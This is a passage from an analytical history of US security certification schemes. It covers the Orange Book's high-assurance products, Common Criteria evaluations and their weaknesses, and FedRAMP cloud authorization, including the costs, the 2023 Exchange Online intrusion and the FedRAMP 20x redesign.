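Digital cancelled the project in 1990 anyway, after a successful field test but before the kernel had a rating. Lipner, who had helped lead the project, attributes the decision to an insufficient market. MacKenzie and Pottinger give the same reason, but Lipner cites their history, so the two accounts are not independent. The engineers evidently still thought well of the design. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) draws lessons from it on access control, layering and verification.

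Export controls may have contributed to the cancellation. As a candidate for the highest class, the kernel would have needed case-by-case export approval. The evidence is circumstantial, because Lipner does not mention export rules where he explains the cancellation. The two explanations overlap, since a product that is hard to export has fewer potential buyers.

Some of the work may have reached customers in another form. Smith reports, citing an employee of Compaq, which later bought Digital, that the kernel ended up in the VAX 8800 computer. Digital did not sell the kernel itself, so this probably refers to the hardware support for it.

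### Who bought the finished systems

Besides the BLACKER network devices, three products completed an A1 evaluation: Honeywell's SCOMP, GEMSOS (then sold by a company called Gemini) and a secure local network from Boeing. According to Smith, none of the three found a market outside a very narrow group of defense customers. Lipner found an updated version of SCOMP on sale from BAE Systems in 2014, under the name STOP-OS, and considered it the only survivor of the highly rated products.

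The Standard Mail Guard had no A1 rating, but the military bought it for much the same work. Secure Computing gave customers its specifications, proofs and analyses directly. Individual sites and the Defense Information Systems Agency used these documents and extensive third-party testing to decide whether to approve the machine. Smith recalls that the NSA adopted it "gleefully" because the agency accepted the assurance argument. People told him that some guards were still running in military command centers in about 2007. The evidence behind a rating was enough for these buyers, who were unusually able to judge it.

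LOCK also led to a commercial product, an internet firewall called Sidewinder, which Secure Computing announced in late 1994. Sidewinder had essentially the same architecture as the mail guard and relied on type enforcement, a mechanism that LOCK's designers had included to meet the Orange Book's integrity requirements. A table specifies which groups of programs may use which kinds of data, and neither users nor privileged programs can override it. An attacker who took over the firewall's mail program, for example, could still reach only the data the table allowed that program to use.

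The mechanism outlasted the proofs. LOCK's software was hard to move to newer hardware, and the NSA did not want to repeat the work with a more portable version. In Smith's view, the agency turned to SELinux, which adds mandatory access control to the Linux operating system, and gave up on formal assurance.

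## Common Criteria and its certificates

The Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book and its European counterpart in 1999. Under the new standard, the vendor, rather than the government, writes the claims about its product and chooses a commercial laboratory to check them. A certificate's value therefore depends on what the vendor chose to claim.

### From security target to certificate

A vendor that wants a certificate for a firewall first writes a security target. This document describes what the firewall protects, against whom and under which assumptions, and specifies which parts the laboratory will examine. The vendor can write its own requirements or adopt a protection profile, which is a set of requirements, usually from buyers, for a class of products.

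The vendor then picks an accredited laboratory and negotiates the price. In the United States, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) oversees the laboratories' evaluations. The NSA and NIST founded NIAP in 1997, and the NSA later took over reviewing evaluations. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by the audit office of Congress, counted ten laboratories a vendor could choose from.

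The laboratory studies the vendor's documents, follows the vendor's instructions to set up the firewall and tests it against the security target. The laboratory's detailed report stays confidential. NIAP's reviewers, called validators, check the work as it proceeds. If they accept it, NIAP issues a certificate, publishes a summary and adds the firewall to its list of validated products.

The certificate applies to one version of the firewall in one configuration. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) classifies the ways evaluations go wrong, drawing on public records and on work at a NIAP-accredited laboratory between 2019 and 2021. Patel points out that a product can get a certificate even if the vendor left its most popular features outside the evaluation boundary, so that nobody examined them.

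Other governments accept the certificate too. In October 1998 the United States, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom agreed to recognize each other's evaluations up to the fourth of seven levels. A vendor then no longer needed separate evaluations for the American and European markets. By February 2006 the arrangement had 22 members, nine of which issued certificates while the rest only accepted them. It now has more than thirty members.

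### What an assurance level measures

The seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs) describe how deeply the laboratory examined the product. The table condenses GAO's summary.

| Level | Focus | What the evaluation involves |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionality | Independent tests against a specification and a look at the user guidance |
| EAL2 | Structure | Enough examination for low to moderate assurance |
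| EAL3 | Methodology | Selective checks of the vendor's own tests, and evidence that the vendor looked for obvious vulnerabilities |
| EAL4 | Methodology and design | An independent search for obvious vulnerabilities; meant for conventional commercial products |
| EAL5 | Semiformal design | A rigorous development approach and resistance to moderately capable attackers |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design | Resistance to highly capable attackers; meant for specialized products at high risk |
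| EAL7 | Formal design | Complete independent confirmation of the vendor's test results; meant for extremely high risk |

A product can earn a high assurance level for a modest security claim. Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned an EAL4 certificate in 2002 under the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which carried over the main features of the Orange Book's C2 class. GAO describes that profile as protecting against "inadvertent or casual attempts to breach the system security". Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, criticized the Windows evaluation. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) summarizes his conclusion that the EAL4 rating had little practical meaning unless users were well managed and not hostile, as the evaluation assumed.

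The laboratory could check carefully that file permissions worked among honest colleagues who sometimes made mistakes, without having to establish whether Windows would withstand a determined intruder. An agency that put a Windows 2000 server on the internet was relying on protection that the evaluation did not cover, even though every statement in the certificate was true. Microsoft kept seeking EAL4 certificates, and TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) reports another batch.

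Norway's scheme issued a certificate for a network camera whose security target treated the local network as trustworthy. According to the certification report, "Attackers have no chance to connect any malicious devices into the local network". Janovsky and colleagues infer that the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network interface, where most buyers would expect an attack. Patel describes a subtler version, in which the vendor assigns a function such as checking passwords to the customer's directory server. The laboratory then assumes that the function works instead of evaluating it. One such change may be reasonable, but several can leave the laboratory with little to evaluate.

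### The purchasing mandate of July 2002

In January 2000, the government gave vendors a strong reason to seek certificates by issuing National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Policy No. 11 (NSTISSP 11), which it revised in June 2003. From July 1, 2002, agencies could buy commercial products with security functions for national security systems only if the products had passed a NIAP evaluation, a Common Criteria evaluation in another member country, or an evaluation under NIST's separate program for cryptographic modules. National security systems handle classified information, intelligence work, military command or weapons. Certified products were optional for other federal systems.

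The policy exempted products that agencies had already bought and let agencies defer compliance case by case when certified products did not meet their needs or lacked current technology. These deferrals resembled the waivers that had weakened the Orange Book. Even so, the number of certified products grew quickly. GAO counted about 20 in January 2002 and 127 in February 2006, with another 142 under evaluation. By August 2006, according to the Common Criteria Portal (2006), the US scheme had issued 154 certificates, about twice as many as the 76 Orange Book evaluations that Lipner counted over 14 years. The scheme was new in 2002 and would probably have grown anyway, but vendors had little reason to pay for an evaluation unless they wanted national security customers.

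NIAP struggled to keep up with evaluations. Five to seven products entered evaluation each month, while the program lost about ten validators in fiscal year 2005. Replacements needed 12 to 24 months of training, and NIAP's director told GAO that the work did not attract recent graduates.

Vendors paid a lot for each certificate. Shostack's *Common Criteria* quotes figures that Jean Schaffer, then director of NIAP, gave in 2004. An evaluation at EAL2 cost $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months, and one at EAL4 cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years. In GAO's data from laboratories, evaluations at EAL2 to EAL4 cost no more than $350,000 and took no more than 25 months. The two sets of figures may measure different things. GAO found that vendors timed an evaluation from the day they decided to seek a certificate, whereas laboratories timed it from the day the vendor signed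 the contract. Writing the required documents took another six months on average before testing could begin.

In the invented email server example, being careful is profitable only if the certificate costs less than $60 a copy. At Schaffer's range of EAL4 costs, a vendor would have to sell 5,000 to 12,500 certified copies to break even. A large vendor could do that easily. John Pescatore of the research firm Gartner thought that vendors with annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million could not, and he told FCW's *GAO* (2006) that NIAP should subsidize them or lower prices.

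### What agencies and vendors got for the money

GAO surveyed 24 federal agencies, 18 of which had bought NIAP-evaluated products. Fifteen of the 18 reported benefits. Eleven said the availability of evaluated products helped them decide what to buy, and nine said the process gave them thorough and accurate documentation. These answers show that agencies found the certificates useful for purchasing, but not that the products were harder to break into.

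Better evidence comes from the flaws that vendors fixed during evaluation. In Nextgov's *NIAP chief touts Common Criteria* (2004), Schaffer said that evaluations had removed exploitable flaws from 30 percent of the products and led vendors to add or extend security features in about 40 percent. NIAP officials later told GAO that evaluators found flaws in nearly every product and that each evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Those flaws probably include some that attackers could not have exploited. One laboratory said that all 90 products it had evaluated had documentation errors.

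Vendors could also deal with a flaw by excluding the affected feature from the evaluation. The product then passed, but customers could still receive the flawed feature. GAO does not report how often this happened.

Schaffer also said that every product evaluated so far had received approval. Shostack explains that vendors could keep correcting and resubmitting their products in private, while the public saw only the final report. In his view, the certificate mostly showed that a vendor wanted government business and had produced a lot of documentation. This is a serious weakness, because a certificate can solve the lemons problem only if careless vendors find it harder to earn. Careless vendors presumably needed more rounds of correction, which took time and money, but buyers could not see how many rounds a product had gone through. Schaffer's figure also leaves out vendors that gave up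 before finishing the evaluation.

NIAP could not say how much the evaluations had improved security. GAO found that NIAP had not collected data on what the laboratories discovered and what vendors fixed, partly because nondisclosure agreements protected the results, and recommended that it consider collecting them. The Defense Department's deputy chief information officer, Priscilla Guthrie, replied that NIAP had been collecting such data since 2004, according to FCW. Even a full count of fixes would not have shown whether certified products suffered fewer successful attacks than similar uncertified products.

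By 2007 some participants had lost patience. Wesley Higaki, who ran product certification at the security company Symantec, told the trade publication GCN that his company was "just going through the motions". Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, said that laboratories tested only paperwork, which is an exaggeration, since even EAL1 evaluations include independent tests. Shapiro objected more precisely that even the highest levels did not require a search through the code for bugs, although they did require a rigorous match between the code and its specification.

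### Who chooses the laboratory

Anderson had warned that vendors would look for lenient laboratories. Shapiro told GCN in 2007 that vendors were negotiating with evaluators and "walking down the street to a second evaluator" when the first refused what they wanted. He insisted that people had observed this but named no cases. Paller said some foreign laboratories were making a fortune because they were easier than American ones.

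Mutual recognition makes a lenient laboratory more valuable to vendors, because its certificates are valid in every member country. Even if the United States supervised its own laboratories closely, it could still have to accept a certificate based on weaker work abroad. Buyers could not check an evaluation by repeating it, because the laboratory's detailed report was confidential. Shapiro wanted all the evidence to be public, including the source code, but vendors of proprietary software were unlikely to accept that.

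The scheme has two safeguards. NIST accredits the American laboratories and reviews them every year, and NIAP's validators check each evaluation. Accreditation shows that a laboratory is competent and follows the standards, but GAO notes that it does not guarantee the quality of any particular evaluation. Validators see what the evaluators recorded, so they can catch a missing test more easily than one done with little effort.

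Patel's account suggests that leniency does the most damage in the search for vulnerabilities. Functional tests follow written steps, so a laboratory has little room to be lenient. The vulnerability search has no set steps, and its depth depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. Patel cites a certified device for entering payment card PINs. Attackers could defeat it by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal communication line, a cheap attack that no evaluator had thought of.

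Janovsky and colleagues also consider the vendors' payments a conflict of interest that undermines the whole system. They cite earlier researchers who thought this was one reason NIST was moving away from independent laboratories in its own cryptographic program. The incentive is plain, but the evidence that it changes results is mainly testimony and a few notorious products. Nobody seems to have compared strict and lenient laboratories systematically. Similar doubts apply to the private firms that assess cloud services for the government.

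### Matching certificates with known flaws

Janovsky and colleagues made the first large attempt to check certified products against the flaws later found in them. Their software, sec-certs, collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the official Common Criteria website, along with more than 10,000 related documents. It then compared each product's vendor, name and version with entries in the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's public catalogue. When the researchers checked a sample of 100 certificates by hand, 89 percent of the matches were correct.

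The researchers found at least one known vulnerability for 362 certificates, or 7 percent of the total. This is a minimum, because only 684 certificates matched any product entry in the vulnerability database, and vendors do not report every flaw. Slightly more than half of those 684 had a known vulnerability, but that share probably overstates the rate for all certified products, since the database tends to list products in which somebody has already found a flaw. The researchers' software also counted flaws anywhere in a product, including parts outside the evaluation.

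About 59 percent of the vulnerabilities became public after the product received its certificate. The other 41 percent were public before then, but the certified version may have included the patch, and the certification documents often do not show whether it did. The most common types of mistake, led by buffer overflows (writing data past the end of the memory set aside for it), were much the same as in open-source software, most of which has no certificate.

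The study also tested whether more deeply evaluated products had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. It used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near zero when two quantities are unrelated. The correlation between a product's EAL and its number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, no different from chance. The correlation between EAL and the average severity of the vulnerabilities was −0.28, so products at higher levels tended to have somewhat less severe ones.

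Individual requirements correlated with severity slightly more strongly than the overall level did. For six of the nine that Janovsky and colleagues examined, including test coverage, independent testing and vulnerability assessment, the correlation was between −0.24 and −0.35. They call these relationships strong, but "modest" would be fairer. The correlations also do not prove that evaluation made the products safer. A vendor may seek a high level for a simple product that would have had few serious flaws anyway, and security researchers examine some products much more closely than others.

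The researchers left smart cards out of these statistics because the smart card industry rarely reports its flaws to the database. The best-known failure of certification involved smart cards. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated encryption keys. An attacker could calculate a card's private key from its public one and then, for example, forge the owner's signature. Laboratories had evaluated the chips at high assurance levels and concluded that they resisted highly capable attackers.

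Estonia's national identity cards contained such chips. In June 2017 an Austrian company sent all EU members a warning that named two affected products and the firm that had assembled them, but not Infineon. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before municipal elections in which citizens could vote online with the cards.

Janovsky and colleagues reconstructed what a reader could have learned from the certificates. Starting with the two products in the warning, a reader could have found the certificates of two chips, and then more than a hundred other certificates that mentioned them. Estonia's card was not among them, because it used a different chip with the same cryptographic software. A specialist who noticed the shared software could have found the card, but an automatic search could not. The flaw had spread because vendors reused certified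 components in other certified products, which is otherwise an efficient way to avoid repeating evaluations.

### The certified version or the patched one

Like Orange Book ratings, Common Criteria certificates were often issued after newer versions of the product had come out. Daniel Kent of the network equipment maker Cisco told FCW that evaluations commonly took 10 to 18 months, by which time products could be obsolete. In GAO's survey, ten of the 18 agencies that bought certified products complained that the list lacked the latest versions, and seven could not find products they needed. Washington Technology's *Could Common Criteria be better with vendor input?* (2007) also reports that agencies might have to install obsolete software to comply with the policy.

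Evaluating a product during its development would save time. Helmut Kurth of the testing firm atsec told FCW that a laboratory could then finish in two to four weeks. GAO visited one vendor that had entered evaluation before releasing its product. Higaki wanted to make early evaluation normal by letting vendors submit a less detailed security target sooner. NIAP's director in 2007, Audrey Dale, refused because the agency wanted to evaluate finished products. A laboratory that examines unfinished software may have to repeat its work when the code changes.

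The problem continues after certification. When the vendor releases a security patch, a customer can either install it and no longer run the certified version, or keep the certified version, which has a flaw that attackers now know about. Vendors can have the certificate extended to a slightly changed product without a full evaluation, but Patel observes that this procedure is slower than attackers are.

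Janovsky and colleagues read 25 such extensions for products found to have a vulnerability after certification. One vendor left the flawed feature in the product and updated the manual so that customers would keep it switched off. Another fixed three vulnerabilities three years after certification, although all three had been public before the product was certified. In several cases the vendor argued that the flaw lay outside the evaluated part of the product and gave its reasons in a confidential report.

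Customers also move away from the certified configuration without noticing. An administrator might enable an outdated encryption method so that an old program can connect, or forget to reverse a setting after fixing a fault. The certificate stays valid but no longer describes the machine in use. Patel adds that the instructions for the certified configuration are often in a separate supplement that administrators never read. Patel recommends building in a command that shows administrators whether a device is still in its certified configuration, as some vendors already do.

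### Where certification suited the product

Smart cards suit this system better than operating systems do. A smart card does only a few things, its software seldom changes, and its designers have to assume that a thief may have it. Certificates above the basic EAL4 requirements once made up about 40 percent of the total, and they come mostly from chips and smart cards. Sec-certs found only two separate vulnerabilities affecting certified smart cards, ROCA and a flaw in a chip family that Google used in its Titan security key. The low count is weak evidence of quality because the industry avoids the public vulnerability database, and ROCA alone affected at least 16 certificates.

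The published certification documents can also help researchers trace a flaw to its source, a use the scheme's founders may not have had in mind. Researchers who found a flaw called Minerva in a smart card used the card's certificate to trace it to a cryptographic toolbox with its own certificate. The toolbox's security target described two sets of functions, one fast and one protected against attackers who measure the chip's power consumption. The card's developers had probably used the fast set by mistake. Janovsky and colleagues think nobody could have worked this out without the certification documents.

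Evaluation may also have improved how vendors work. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said it improved their development process, and laboratory officials said vendors often adopted its test methods for other products. In Nextgov's *NSA, DOD push Common Criteria for civilians* (2003), an official said Defense Department experts had unofficially found less need for patching when the requirement was part of a larger security policy. The vendors' praise deserves some weight because they also complained freely about cost and delay, though having paid for an evaluation may have made them reluctant to call it useless.

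Richard Smith, whose figures on LOCK showed the cost of high assurance, had also worked on evaluations at Secure Computing. Jackson (2007) reports in *The Common Criteria* that Smith thought evaluations make products more secure, but that vendors still have to judge whether the improvement justifies the expense. If too many vendors decide it doesn't, Smith said, nobody benefits from the scheme.

### One profile for each kind of product

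NIAP responded to its backlog by accepting fewer products. In September 2007 it announced that from October it would take products that complied with a US government protection profile and products at EAL4 or above. Vendors still had to submit letters identifying customers in the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. Dale acknowledged to GCN that the program had narrowed and become more focused on the government, although its founders had also hoped to influence the private sector.

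NIAP later stopped using assurance levels. It now requires "exact conformance", so a product's security target must contain every requirement in the relevant protection profile and can add only the options that the profile allows. All network devices, for example, must meet the same requirements and pass the same published tests. Groups with members from government and industry write and update the profiles, according to NIAP's *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023). Vendors still need certification against these profiles to sell products for use in national security systems.

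Exact conformance solves the problem of the Windows 2000 certificate, because a vendor can no longer choose its own assumptions about attackers. It also makes products easier to compare, which addresses Schaefer's main worry about giving up the single scale. In return, the United States gave up grading evaluations by depth. To analyze vulnerabilities, evaluators search for publicly known flaws and then run tests based on what they find. The analysis assumes an attacker with limited time and standard equipment, but products for national security systems are likely to face much more capable attackers.

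Common tests catch real discrepancies. Patel gives the example of a security target that lists twelve encryption options when the device offers only nine. Evaluators also present deliberately broken digital certificates to see whether the device rejects them for the right reason. Other requirements are much harder to test. A device has to shut down if its source of random numbers fails, but an evaluator often cannot make it fail without a specially modified version of the software, which is not the version customers buy. Checking the random numbers themselves requires more raw data than some devices can store, so evaluators write scripts to move the data off in pieces.

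Patel groups such problems into nine classes and attributes seven of them to vendors' decisions before the evaluation, such as choosing a profile without checking whether their product met it. Vendors could easily avoid most of these, since the tests are public and they can run them first. The other two classes, shallow vulnerability analysis and drift from the certified version, come from the design of the scheme. The classification rests partly on one person's work at one laboratory and doesn't include how often the problems occur.

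The European Union has kept graded levels. A 2024 Commission regulation created the European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC), whose certificates are valid in all member states. Its two levels, "substantial" and "high", depend on how capable an attacker the vulnerability analysis assumes. Certification is voluntary unless another law requires it. Certificate holders must also handle vulnerabilities that emerge later and report on them to the issuing body. This requirement addresses part of the problem with patches.

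Americans and Europeans therefore still use the same standard but no longer evaluate products the same way. Under the international arrangement, revised in 2014, members now generally recognize each other's certificates only up to EAL2, unless the product follows a profile that the members developed together. Patel considers it an open question whether the two approaches will converge or split into regional systems.

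Patel also expects trouble with products that contain machine learning. A protection profile works because its writers can list what a device must do, such as which encryption methods it may use, and a laboratory can check each item. A learned classifier's behavior is not specified as a list, and every retraining produces a new version. Patel finds it unclear what a security requirement for such a component should assert, or what a prescribed test would involve.

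## FedRAMP and the authorization of cloud services

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product, but a cloud service has no fixed version. The provider runs it in its own data centers, can change it at any time, and holds the agency's data. In 2010 OMB began requiring agencies to use cloud services where feasible. At first each agency vetted services on its own, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently. In December 2011 OMB created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which assesses a service once so that many agencies can reuse the result. GSA runs the program.

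### One small provider's route to approval

A provider first assesses how much harm would result if its service leaked, corrupted or lost federal data. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes three impact levels: low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm, and high for severe or catastrophic harm, as with law enforcement or health systems. Each level has a baseline, a list of required safeguards ("controls") drawn from a NIST catalogue. In April 2023, about 76 percent of the authorizations agencies were using were at the moderate level and 17 percent at the high level.

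The provider hires and pays an accredited outside assessor to test the controls, much as vendors pay laboratories under the Common Criteria. An agency official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and, if so, signs an authorization to operate. The first agency to authorize a service is its sponsor. Providers could once apply instead to a Joint Authorization Board of chief information officers from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA, but the board took few of them, so most needed a sponsor. The board processed fewer providers in its last four years combined than the 26 that entered a pilot in 2025, according to FedRAMP (2025).

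Suppose a company with 30 employees sells software for scheduling workplace inspections, and an agency wants to use it. The company built the software for commercial customers, so it first has to replace its encryption with a version that meets federal standards. It may also have to set up a separate copy of the service for agencies and run tasks such as vulnerability scanning in both copies. The company is invented, but providers and agencies reported these costs to GAO.

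The company then asks the agency to be its sponsor. The agency may want the software but be reluctant to take on the work of sponsoring it, the cost of which the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) put at about $380,000 per service. If the agency agrees, the company writes a security plan that explains how it meets each control. The whole package can run to hundreds or thousands of pages, according to *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026), an article in FedTech, a magazine published by the technology reseller CDW.

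Next, the assessor tests the service and reports its findings, and the provider lists the weaknesses it has not yet fixed, with a date for fixing each. One provider paid about $367,000 for the assessment alone. The agency reviews everything, asks for corrections and signs the authorization. FedRAMP staff then check the package and may ask for more corrections before they list the service as authorized. ExecutiveBiz's *RegScale CISO Discusses FedRAMP 20x* puts the usual time at 18 to 24 months.

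One small business told GAO that it had spent $3 million on labor, contractors, the assessor and changes to its infrastructure. If the scheduling company spends as much and earns $150,000 a year from each agency (another invented figure), it will take 20 years to break even with only its sponsor as a customer, or four years with five agencies.

After approval, the company has to report vulnerabilities and incidents, and an assessor comes back periodically. A second agency can reuse the package, but its own official still has to accept the risk and sign.

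### What agencies and providers spent

GAO questioned six agencies and 13 providers about authorizations from 2020 to 2022. Five of the agencies could estimate what they had spent to sponsor a total of 59 services.

| Agency | Services with an estimate | Estimated cost per service |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | 7 | $12,000 to $378,000 |
| Health and Human Services, department level | 16 | $69,000 on average |
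| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 2 | $16,000 on average |
| Small Business Administration | 2 | $18,000 on average |
| Treasury | 5 | $205,000 to $706,000 |
| Veterans Affairs | 27 | $380,000 on average |

These figures are hard to compare. Homeland Security and Treasury included the cost of authorizing their own systems that used the service, while VA multiplied average hours by an average wage. The agencies had no common method because OMB had never told them how to track these costs.

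Eight providers reported costs totaling about $12.4 million, an average of $1.55 million each. Individual costs ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million. The true average is probably higher, because four of the eight left out labor and contractors. The reported average is several times what a Common Criteria evaluation at EAL4 cost in 2004, though those figures also left out some of the vendor's own work.

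FedRAMP was meant partly to save the government money, but nobody can tell whether it does without reliable cost data. GAO recommended that OMB have agencies track what they spend on sponsoring cloud services. MeriTalk reported that David Hinchman, who led the GAO review, was still asking for this after OMB rewrote its FedRAMP policy in 2024.

### Uptake and reuse

FedRAMP had authorized 300 services by April 2023, about four times the number of Orange Book evaluations, and 92 more were in process. GAO also counted the authorizations in use at the 24 largest agencies, counting each authorization once for every agency that used it.

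| Date | Authorizations in use | Average increase per month since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 390 | |
| July 2019 | 926 | 21 |
| April 2023 | 1,478 | 12 |

Dividing 1,478 authorizations by 300 services gives about five agencies per service, so agencies do reuse authorizations. Reuse was uneven, with six agencies using at least 100 authorizations each and thirteen using fewer than 50. Growth slowed after 2019, although federal demand for cloud services presumably did not slow.

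OMB requires agencies to use FedRAMP, but it did not closely check that they did. For the first quarter of fiscal year 2023, nine agencies reported using cloud services without an authorization. One of them was GSA, which runs FedRAMP. Fourteen others reported using only authorized services. VA and Treasury must have been among the fourteen, yet both told GAO that they had used unauthorized services. They may have stopped by that quarter, but GAO also found that OMB had not made sure the reports were complete. Agencies' reasons for using unauthorized services included specialized needs and services that predated FedRAMP. Agencies had given similar reasons for waiving the Orange Book.

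### The sponsor bottleneck

A provider needed an agency customer to get an authorization, but agency customers were harder to win without one. Four of the providers GAO questioned, two of them small businesses, had trouble finding a sponsor. Agencies told them that they wanted the service but could not spare the money or staff. Five of the six agencies said they lacked the funds, staff or time to sponsor providers. Nicole Thompson, FedRAMP's security director, told a conference in 2026 that many providers had run into this barrier and that start-ups put off selling to the government until they had more capital.

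Some of the trouble came from how contracting staff read the rules. In July 2026, VA had to clarify that a provider does not need an existing FedRAMP certification to win a cloud contract (Edwards 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). If officials demand the certification at the bidding stage, only companies that already have one can compete.

A small provider can save work by running its software on a platform that has an authorization. The platform's owner has already documented controls such as physical security, and the provider "inherits" them. Knox Systems, which sells access to such platforms, advises vendors to document what they inherit. The provider still has to account for its own code and settings, and it depends on the platform's owner for its federal business. A weakness in the platform could also expose every service that runs on it.

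FedRAMP probably favors large providers, since $3 million is a minor expense for a company that sells to dozens of agencies. GAO warned that the difficulties could deter small businesses, but it did not count how many gave up. Large providers might dominate federal cloud computing even without FedRAMP because of their scale.

### The Exchange Online intrusion

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read mail in Microsoft's Exchange Online, the email service that many agencies use. They got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The victims included users of Microsoft's Government Community Cloud, which FedRAMP had authorized, according to ProPublica.

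The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how the hackers got in. The board was a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents for the government. When a user logs in, Microsoft issues a token, a piece of data that identifies the user to the mail server, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can make a token for any user the key covers. The hackers had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Because of a separate flaw, Microsoft's servers also accepted tokens signed with that key for company and agency accounts.

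Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. But it replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped doing so that year after a large outage. It had not finished a system to replace them automatically, and nothing alerted its staff when a key was too old. When the board finished its report in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had stolen the key.

The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that flagged unusual entries in a log of who had opened which mail. They could see the log only because the department had bought Microsoft's more expensive license. Agencies with the standard license used the same FedRAMP-authorized email service without access to that log.

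The board called the intrusion preventable and blamed Microsoft's security culture. It also found that federal compliance rules did not consistently require sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens. An assessor could therefore have tested every required control correctly and still missed the problem. Other large providers had better protection. Google, for example, had rebuilt its identity system after an earlier attack so that, in most cases, it accepts only tokens it has a record of issuing. A FedRAMP authorization does not show whether a provider has taken such steps, so it did not help agencies tell careful providers from careless ones on this point.

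The board recommended that FedRAMP periodically re-examine old authorizations of widely used services, convene government experts for special reviews after serious incidents, and require providers to give customers security logs for free. It also wanted CISA to publish each year which of the recommended practices the major providers followed, and to name any that refused to answer. A buyer could use such a list to compare providers, which they can't do with an authorization.

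A single intrusion is weak evidence of FedRAMP's overall effect. Neither GAO nor the board compared how often attackers broke into authorized and unauthorized services. The controls may well have prevented other attacks that nobody heard about.

### How GCC High won approval

Microsoft also sells GCC High, a version of its government cloud for more sensitive data. In March 2026 ProPublica reported how GCC High obtained its authorization, drawing on internal FedRAMP documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

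The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High in early 2020 and sent it to FedRAMP that April. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data travels between the company's servers and where it is encrypted, and agreed to start with Exchange Online alone. Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where the data is encrypted and decrypted, and later diagrams lacked the detail the reviewers wanted. The reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this information. John Bergin, who represented Microsoft in the talks, replied that FedRAMP had no standard for such diagrams, so something was always missing.

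Two assessment firms that Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP they could not get enough information either, according to a former reviewer. FedRAMP encouraged these warnings because it knew the firms might hesitate to criticize a paying client in an official report. Kratos stands by its assessment and denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. If the reviewer's account is right, the official assessment agencies relied on was more favorable than what the assessors privately thought.

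In October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended its review of Microsoft's GCC High and told the company it would have to start over. Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which got through only two of the product's many services. The team found problems in how Microsoft looked for and fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorized GCC High on December 26, 2024, with conditions, and warned agencies of unknown risks in a cover report.

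By then, refusing authorization would have been very disruptive. Agencies may use a service while FedRAMP reviews it, and GCC High had spread to other departments and to defense contractors during the dispute. The team wrote that a refusal would affect the agencies already using it. The long review therefore strengthened Microsoft's position, whereas a small provider that supplied incomplete documents would probably have lost its sponsor.

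Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and has met the conditions. It also says, in its account of the process, that agency officials make the final decision to accept the risk. But those officials often lack the staff to examine such a system themselves, so they rely on FedRAMP.

### A law, a memorandum and a redesign

Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in December 2022. Until then, its only basis was an OMB memorandum. The FedRAMP Authorization Act replaced the Joint Authorization Board with a new FedRAMP Board and set up an advisory committee with members from government and industry. It also gave GSA until December 2023 to automate security assessments. In January 2024, GAO reported that GSA was still buying the technology to do this.

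In July 2024, OMB replaced its 2011 policy with memorandum M-24-15. According to FedRAMP (2025), the memorandum's goals included rapidly enlarging the list of authorized services and streamlining the process through automation. The memorandum also called for FedRAMP to conduct rigorous reviews and to check providers' "complex architectures and encryption schemes". Rapid expansion and rigorous review compete for the same reviewers' time. GSA has since moved away from rigorous review, telling ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is to make sure agencies have enough information, not to decide whether a service is secure enough.

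In March 2025 GSA announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x. Providers can now apply to FedRAMP directly, without a sponsor. They supply data showing that their service meets FedRAMP's "key security indicators", whereas previously they explained in prose how they met each control. Drafts listed 56 indicators for the low level and 61 for the moderate level, according to Knox Systems.

Under the old process, the scheduling company might write two pages about how quickly it installs security patches, and an assessor would look at some of its servers once a year. Under 20x, a program could check every server each day and publish the share that are up to date. An outside assessor still has to confirm that the program measures what the company says it measures. FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026) reports a goal of automating the checks for more than 80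 percent of the requirements.

### Results up to November 2026

FedRAMP tested the new process on low-impact services first. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports 26 complete submissions between May and August 2025, of which staff finished reviewing only 13. FedRAMP reports that a second pilot, for moderate-impact services, ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions. The first three participants in the second pilot had all passed the first, and each got five to six hours with the program's leaders before submitting. Later applicants are unlikely to get as much of the leaders' time.

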